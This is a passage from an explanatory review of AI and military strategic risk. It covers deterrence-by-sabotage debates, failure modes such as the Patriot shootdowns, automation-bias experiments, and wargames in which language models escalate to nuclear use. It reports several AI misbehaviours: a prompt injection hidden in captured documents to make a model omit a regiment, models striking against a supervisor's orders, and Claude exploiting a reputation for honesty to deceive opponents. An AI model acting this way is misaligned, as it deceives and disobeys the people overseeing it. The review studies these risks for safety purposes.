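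Critics soon questioned whether the threat would work, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. One worry is that a state can't stop a project it doesn't know about, and that poor intelligence could lead it to attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say they come from the race itself, with or without MAIM. They are right about that, but a policy of being ready to attack on poor intelligence could still make mistaken attacks more frequent unless the inspections come first.

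Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line for MAIM. David Abecassis of MIRI, an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. The reply is that in most projections this would take months to years, and that deterrence can work with a vague line. For example, nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although Washington has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

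The power grid is not a very good comparison, because a blackout is a public event. AI already does part of AI research, and its share can grow week by week without any visible change at the data centre. Inspectors might have to decide whether a company that still employs a few human supervisors has crossed the line.

AI development is harder to sabotage when it is dispersed. Mueller notes that American AI is spread over many companies and sites, so crippling it with missiles would take far more than a few small strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need enormous, hot data centres that are difficult to hide, and that chip supplies are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Their answer is convincing only while the best AI needs so much hardware in one place, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that development may become less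 centralised.

Sabotage might not deter anyone, even if it usually succeeds. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and another RAND colleague argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If dominance is worth 100 times the cost of the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined state, because the state must spend heavily on protection and its defiance reveals its intentions.

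Escalation is perhaps the most serious objection, since a missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. They expect agreed steps to keep any conflict limited, with early, mild sabotage serving as a warning. But they also say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible. These two claims fit together badly, because a training run that fails for no apparent reason slows the project without warning anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats.

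### New work on preventive attack

Recent models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Sabotage yields one point more than cooperation whatever the rival does, so both countries choose it and get 1 point each.

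In Root's work, mutual sabotage results from the race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent the race. Root finds that the prospect of wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the race worse. Repetition usually helps cooperation in such games because a player can punish cheating in the next round, but it helps less when one side may win outright and end the game. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

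*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a gloomier answer. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails and I the initial loss from striking. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π. With I = 1 and D = 100, victory must be worth more than 910 if the strike has a 10% chance of success, but only more than about 12 if the chance is 90%. A secure second-strike capability keeps π low, so both sides wait for fear of the damage.

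No such retaliation protects a state that waits in the AGI race. The model assumes that waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the damage D drops out of the calculation and a state races however bad the disaster would be. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. The size of the disaster matters again if each additional project adds its own risk of losing control, or if one state's restraint leads the other to slow down.

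Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that real governments would start a preventive war: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war over something that looks harmless, drawing on *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. This suggests that the evidence that would prevent a mistaken attack could also provoke a deliberate one.

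*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to crush them. In the bargaining example, the declining state would stay at peace if it trusted its rival to leave it more than 0.1 of the prize in the second period. Complete trust is therefore unnecessary, but the rising state has to make its promise believable before it becomes strong enough to break it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for any outcome, with AI systems that can survive an attack and defences that can adapt quickly. An advantage of this strategy is that it does not depend on a rival's trust.

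### Before AGI or after it

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, disagree about when the danger is greatest. Kreps places it before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals' systems can do and assume the worst. The early nuclear age, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, was similar. Once AGI exists, she argues, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or a set of sanctions might play out, and so misread each other less often. She therefore favours a fast, fairly open race to build it.

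Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sees speed as part of the danger and expects the risks to grow with AI's abilities. Under their own safety policies, the leading companies may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, when they once might have had months. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

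The bargaining example supports Brundage on preventive war. A state has a reason to attack if its chance of winning is about to fall by 0.4 all at once, but it never faces such a drop if the chance falls by 0.1 in each of five periods. Kreps's argument is stronger for wars that begin through misunderstanding, but it depends on openness, and rivals in a hurry have little reason to be open. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many experts now expect it within a decade, so the uncertain period may be short whether or not governments try to shorten it.

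### Deterrence without a decisive advantage

Deterrence could also break down without any state becoming dominant. Generous and colleagues describe four ways this might happen, and only the first resembles the disarming strike that Fearon doubts.

- A breakthrough prevents the United States from responding to an attack. The proposed remedy, many different means of retaliation, is a sensible precaution even if the breakthrough is unlikely.
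- Nobody can tell who attacked. Satellites detect missile launches, and scientists can trace nuclear material, so a nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay hidden. AI might help someone design a cyberattack or a slow-acting disease that is very difficult to trace, or flood investigators with false evidence that blames another country.
- A crisis escalates in unfamiliar ways. Covert AI-enabled activity could turn a minor dispute into a major war without the usual intermediate stages. Governments have also not settled whether AI companies and their scientists are lawful targets, or how severe a response an attack on a data centre would deserve. Leaders may be readier to fight if machines do most of the fighting and few of their own people die.
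- The opponent is an AI outside human control, which may not respond to threats at all.

The second problem is probably the most immediate, because it could arise without superintelligence or a large lead, and a small group could exploit it. It also complicates the sabotage proposal. If a data centre burns down and investigators can't tell whether the cause was a rival, a criminal or faulty wiring, the owner may retaliate against the wrong country.

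Generous and colleagues recommend preparing for an AI outside human control rather than threatening it. They propose studying such systems on a computer with no outside connections and setting up dedicated response teams. They also want developers to stop training AI on the methods defenders use to catch it, a practice they compare to handing an enemy the war plans.

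## How military AI fails in unfamiliar ways

An AI system can cause a disaster while still under human control, by making a mistake that its operators do not recognise in time. Officers know roughly what a tired or frightened soldier is likely to get wrong. An AI system may outperform that soldier for months and then fail at something a child would get right, so its good record gives operators little warning.

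*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says that people control an autonomous weapon by predicting how it will behave, including the conditions in which it will fail, and by correcting it when it goes wrong. If nobody predicted the failure, the damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the weapon keeps going before someone steps in. Copies of the weapon make the damage worse because they share the same flaws and are likely to misread the same signal in the same way.

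### Five failure modes

Many AI failures begin with inputs unlike the training data. A program that learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs may miss the same tanks under snow without indicating any uncertainty. This is a particular problem for armed forces because, as the 2023 article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out, AI needs many opportunities for training, whereas war is rare and unpredictable. An army can collect millions of images in peacetime but very little data on how an enemy will behave in war.

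Enemies can also deceive a system with decoys and false signals, or exploit its predictable behaviour, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. If an air-defence system fires at anything that dives steeply towards it, an enemy could send cheap drones into steep dives until the defender runs out of missiles. An enemy could also hide instructions to a language model in a document that it expects the other side to capture. This trick, called prompt injection, might make the model leave a regiment out of its summary.

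A badly specified goal can do harm without any enemy interference. Suppose a commander tells an AI system to plan supply runs so that the army loses as few trucks as possible. The system could achieve this by sending nothing to the units under the heaviest fire, which need supplies most.

Language models also present made-up information as fact, which engineers call hallucination. An officer who asks about an enemy brigade that does not exist might receive a tank count, a commander's name and a position. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that officers will accept answers too readily when they are fluent and include precise coordinates.

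The remaining failure mode is harmful interaction between opposing systems. CSET's *AI Accidents* describes a hypothetical missile-defence system that mistakes glare for missile launches and fires interceptors. This error alone would waste only a few interceptors, but Chinese radar detects them, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

### Normal accidents

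The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have disastrous accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these technologies interact in complex ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. These "normal accidents", as Perrow called them, may be rare, but they will happen eventually.

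Perrow's best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, whose control room had some 2,000 alarms, took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

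Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They are complex and tightly coupled, and unlike a power station, they have an enemy trying to make them fail. An operator who approves each shot can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon might continue until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type make the same mistake elsewhere. Scharre calls the worst case mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

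A small risk becomes a large one if an armed force takes it often enough. Suppose each weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking the wrong target in any hour. If 1,000 of them operate for 100 hours, the chance of at least one such attack is about 63%, if the failures are independent. If the weapons all share a flaw, an accident may be less likely, but it could involve hundreds of them at once.

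Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, extend Perrow's argument to AI generally, because AI systems are already highly complex and becoming more so. But the theory is hard to refute because it predicts that an accident will happen without predicting when, so a believer can attribute any number of safe years to luck.

### Organisations that rarely fail

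Other researchers looked for organisations that ran dangerous, tightly coupled systems but seldom had serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on time spent aboard American aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Nearly all of the crew changes about every 40 months, which ought to make accidents more likely.

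Researchers found that the Navy copes by training people constantly and letting authority shift with circumstances. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck who sees a danger must stop flight operations without first asking a superior, and will not be punished for being wrong. This loosens the coupling that Perrow worried about, because the person nearest the problem can interrupt it.

Such reliability depends on practice. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. An armed force that adopts a new AI model every few months may face the same difficulty, because its crews would have to keep relearning how the system fails. Carrier crews also launch aircraft every day they are at sea, while a missile-defence crew may have no experience of a real attack before it has to stop one.

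### The Patriot shootdowns

Both theories apply to the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Official inquiries examined both shootdowns.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

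The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF used by all coalition aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The American inquiry found that the crew had not been negligent and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*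 (2004), that they had followed the rules.

Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Accounts of this last case differ. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the official inquiry found that one battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. Each report increased the others' confidence, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. In Scharre's account, interference, possibly from nearby radars, had created a false missile track. An operator brought a battery to "ready" without realising it was set to fire automatically, and nobody knows why its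 missile then hit the plane. Interference could explain how people mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, which the official summary does not explain. The accounts still disagree about whether anyone ordered the launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also reported the Patriot's successes. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth. The board blamed the shootdowns on poor IFF, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. It wanted operators to have more control. They would also have needed different training, because officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill in tracking aircraft, according to an Army briefing described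 in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Tornado case looks like a normal accident, in which several unrelated faults combined within a minute. But IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A high-reliability organisation would have treated those exercises as warnings.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem to how the Army bought the software. The contractor took feedback from operators only when the design was nearly complete and hard to change. An earlier Patriot failure supports this explanation. In 1991, a timing error in the software let an Iraqi missile through to a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without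 restarting it. In contrast, during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, an Air Force team that worked closely with users fixed an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours. This is good evidence that early contact with operators helps, although a planning program is much easier to correct than a missile battery under attack.

### Rare targets and false alarms

During the 2003 war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while the Patriots faced nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false targets, more than four for every real one. It fired on only two aircraft, but that was 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

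Decoys defeat an AI that hunts for missile launchers by triggering false alarms, and false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as the target gets rarer. Suppose a navy uses AI to find ships that are smuggling weapons. One ship in 10,000 is guilty, and the detector is right about 99% of guilty ships and 99% of innocent ones. In a million ships, it flags 99 of the 100 guilty ships and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

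An officer told that the detector is "99% accurate" could easily assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be right. That would be true only if half the ships were guilty, as they might be in a test the manufacturer designed. Even if the detector made a tenth as many errors, about 91% of its alarms would still be false. Adding a second detector of the original quality would help more, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. About half the ships that both flagged would then be guilty.

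### Checkers who share a mistake

Armed forces often guard against errors by having several people or systems check the same thing. Suppose a list of targets contains 10,000 errors and three checkers each miss 10% of them. If the checkers work independently, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so about 10 errors go unnoticed. If they all rely on the same AI model, they may all miss the same errors, and as many as 1,000 could go unnoticed.

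Even partly shared blind spots can greatly weaken a set of checkers. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, together they still miss about 5%. The batteries and the command centre in the F/A-18 case may have been such checkers, since each treated the others' reports as confirmation. An intelligence staff could have the same problem if one AI model wrote a report, a second copy reviewed it, and an officer used a third to check the sources. The officer would see three signs of agreement that might all reflect the same model's judgement.

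### The flash crash

Financial markets provide a well-documented case of competing automated systems doing harm together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading, "without regard to price or time".

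The goal was badly specified because the rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next was about 900, and if they exchanged 80,000, the target was 7,200. But much of the trading came from firms whose computers were rapidly passing the same contracts to each other. According to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

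The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-speed traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Deception may also have contributed, since American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day.

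Scharre points out that war has no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt trading. Rivals could agree in advance on a pause for their automated systems, but in a battle each would fear that the other was using it to reload. A market can also recover its losses within an hour, but the loss of a ship in a clash between automated systems is permanent. Scharre thought a whole war was unlikely to move too fast for people to control in the near or medium term, but a brief clash between opposing systems could be enough to start a crisis.

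### What Stanislav Petrov added

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert. A real American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing, although it would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. Petrov drew on knowledge of war that the computer lacked and looked for evidence that did not come from the satellites. He also recognised that, as in the smuggling example, the event the detector was built to find was extremely rare.

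Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, admires Petrov's decision but doubts that it alone prevented a war, although popular accounts say that Petrov saved the world. Podvig wrote for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's post and a decision to act. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after an attack had begun. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that an alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command, which made a launch possible. The leadership would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

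A similar alarm might be more dangerous today. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably changed little.

Like Petrov, the Patriot crews had a chance to stop a machine, but they did not take it. Army researchers blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But the crews were also in a harder position than Petrov, because the Soviet Union had time to wait, while the crew that fired on the Tornado believed a missile would hit them within about a minute. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time and no other source of information.

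### What better models have changed

Scharre wrote in 2016 that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, but this no longer describes the best AI well. A current language model can explain why a first strike with five missiles makes little sense, and it can question an order to attack friendly forces. However, it was probably trained on accounts of Petrov's decision, so its answer about his case is weak evidence of how it would judge a new kind of false alarm.

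Better models make fewer crude errors on unfamiliar inputs and fewer of the most literal misreadings of goals, because they draw on much broader knowledge and can usually infer an instruction's purpose. There is much less public evidence on military systems. In tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry found nothing more recent that would show whether the gap has closed.

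Language models still make things up, although how often they now do so is uncertain. Kane and Chaudhry report that on HalluLens, a test of this tendency, models erred on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that did not exist, models invented answers up to 94% of the time. HalluLens came out in 2025, so these figures probably overstate the problem in the best models of late 2026. Error rates also varied widely between models, which matters to an army choosing between them.

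Deception by an enemy and harmful interaction between systems are harder to reduce by improving a model. An enemy can keep looking for new tricks, and a system that behaves well alone may still react badly to a rival's system that its own builders have never seen.

Shared errors depend on how armed forces use AI as well as on its quality. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose leading models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. This could make checking more independent if staff use different models to check each other, but the benefit would be smaller if the models learned from much the same text. Somebody would have to test how often the models make the same mistakes. The Pentagon has less capacity to do this because its operational testing office lost about half its staff in 2025. Meanwhile, its current strategy calls for adopting new models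 within 30 days of release. The Patriot missile system had decades of testing before 2003, and its crews still encountered some of its failures for the first time in combat.

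## Experiments with people and with language models

Army researchers partly blamed automation bias for the Patriot shootdowns, but nobody can rerun those events with a different computer or a better-trained crew. Researchers can come close with an experiment that gives many people the same task, changes only the advice they receive, and counts how often they follow wrong advice. Since 2024, researchers have also run experiments in which language models advise a government or play its leader in an invented crisis.

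### People with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised on five aircraft, with immediate feedback, then classified ten more in 7 or 10 seconds each with part of the picture hidden. After most answers, a "team member" offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

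People changed their answer 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, their chance of switching depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong also switched more often after AI advice (more than 25% of the time) than those who got all five right (18%).

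This is weaker evidence of over-trust than it seems, because switching is sensible when the advice is correct. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the figure for the most knowledgeable people probably rests on a small group. Background in AI, even combined with age, education and the other factors, predicted very little about who would switch, so an armed force could not find safe operators by giving recruits a quiz on AI.

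Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted mistakes directly, using the easier rounds, in which people could find the answer by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the error rates estimated with the paper's statistical model are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

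Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser was reliable. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had finished its testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it. The difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. However, the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between.

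Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, although some participants may simply have trusted their own eyes. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. Training that only teaches officers to doubt AI could therefore make such errors more common.

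The experiments may understate automation bias in a real military unit. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The AI adviser in these experiments was wrong about half the time, which gave careful participants little reason to relax, whereas a missile crew may see its system perform correctly for months.

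Evidence from serving officers is limited. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in the US military by Paul Lushenko and a study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow. They report that some military participants trusted AI in principle but had a "conservative understanding" of how to use and supervise it.

The adviser in the aircraft experiments only identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. A language model can also explain its advice and answer objections, which might make its errors easier to spot or easier to believe. Recent experiments with language models as nuclear advisers measure what the models recommend, but not what an officer does with the recommendation.

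### The first simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight invented countries. In each simulation, one model ran all eight for 14 simulated days. It chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began calmly, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored each action by its severity, so a nuclear strike added far more points than a military exercise.

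Researchers ran simulations with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and all five showed significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. These escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern, so a user could not assume after several peaceful simulations that the next would be peaceful.

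Later work partly confirmed these results. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple safeguards to an earlier wargame design and substantially reduced escalation. This suggests that some of the escalation came from how researchers set up the models.

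To judge whether models are unusually aggressive, researchers need to know what people would do in the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. Overall, the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

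The number of actions and their aggressiveness also changed depending on whether the researchers asked a model for a team's decision directly or had it write out the team's discussion first. In these discussions, the simulated players hardly responded to each other, and the models did not account for the players' backgrounds and preferences. A real team might include a cautious diplomat who talks a general out of an attack, and these simulations would probably not reproduce that.

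### Payne's nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three newer models against each other in longer games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the better nuclear forces and the other the larger army. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Any nuclear action, including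 a threat, had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. In 20 of the 21, at least one side used nuclear weapons, starting with "tactical" strikes on military targets. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing less severe actions. Claude never went beyond threatening cities.

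King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the 95% figure to nuclear threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applied it to the use of nuclear weapons. Payne's paper supports both, because both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of games and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95%. However, Payne's counts of all-out war include accidents, and accidents of some kind occurred in 86% of games, so deliberate nuclear use may have been somewhat less common than 95%.

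No model made a concession, even a symbolic one, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the original positions, which made up 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down to a less severe action on its next turn only 25% of the time.

The rules of the game partly explain this. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and gained more if the difference in severity was large. A side that gained enough territory won outright. If one side used a nuclear weapon and the other proposed a ceasefire, the side proposing the ceasefire would lose a lot of territory. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result. In a real crisis, a government might gain allies through restraint and lose them by using nuclear weapons.

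### The effect of a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so cautious that its opponents learned they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

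In games against other models, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline and in one of the four without. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if those nine cases had fallen at random among the 12 games, they would have included all eight deadline games less than 2% of the time (4 ÷ 220).

Differences between the scenarios are a more plausible alternative explanation. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, whereas in two of the four deadline scenarios the model read that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack or overthrow its government. One of these prompts also included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

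The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a scenario about a dispute over mineral deposits, in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even though the country's survival was not at stake. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was enforced, although the prompt said that survival depended on striking first. Anyone testing a model for military use should therefore try it in both slow and urgent crises.

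### The reasons the models gave

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. On the last turn of one dispute over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In another game, it ordered several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident then turned them into all-out war.

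Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. On this view, training made the model slower to escalate but still able to do so. Payne adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

Claude built a reputation for honesty and then exploited it. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its public signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels they were more severe than it had announced 70% of the time. It could also be cautious. When told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent, it noted that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and opened one game by choosing to return to the original positions. Gemini tried to seem erratic, writing, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

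The models could recognise a danger and still fail to act on it, as intelligence services have done. Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of one 12-turn game. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but then predicted only another threat.

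These explanations may not describe the real causes of the models' choices. Payne made the models write their assessment and forecast before choosing an action, so they could not simply justify a decision they had already written. Payne also notes that the behaviour often matched the reasoning. But in the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and did little about it. Payne says that researchers face the same problem with human leaders, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones.

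### One model in three experiments

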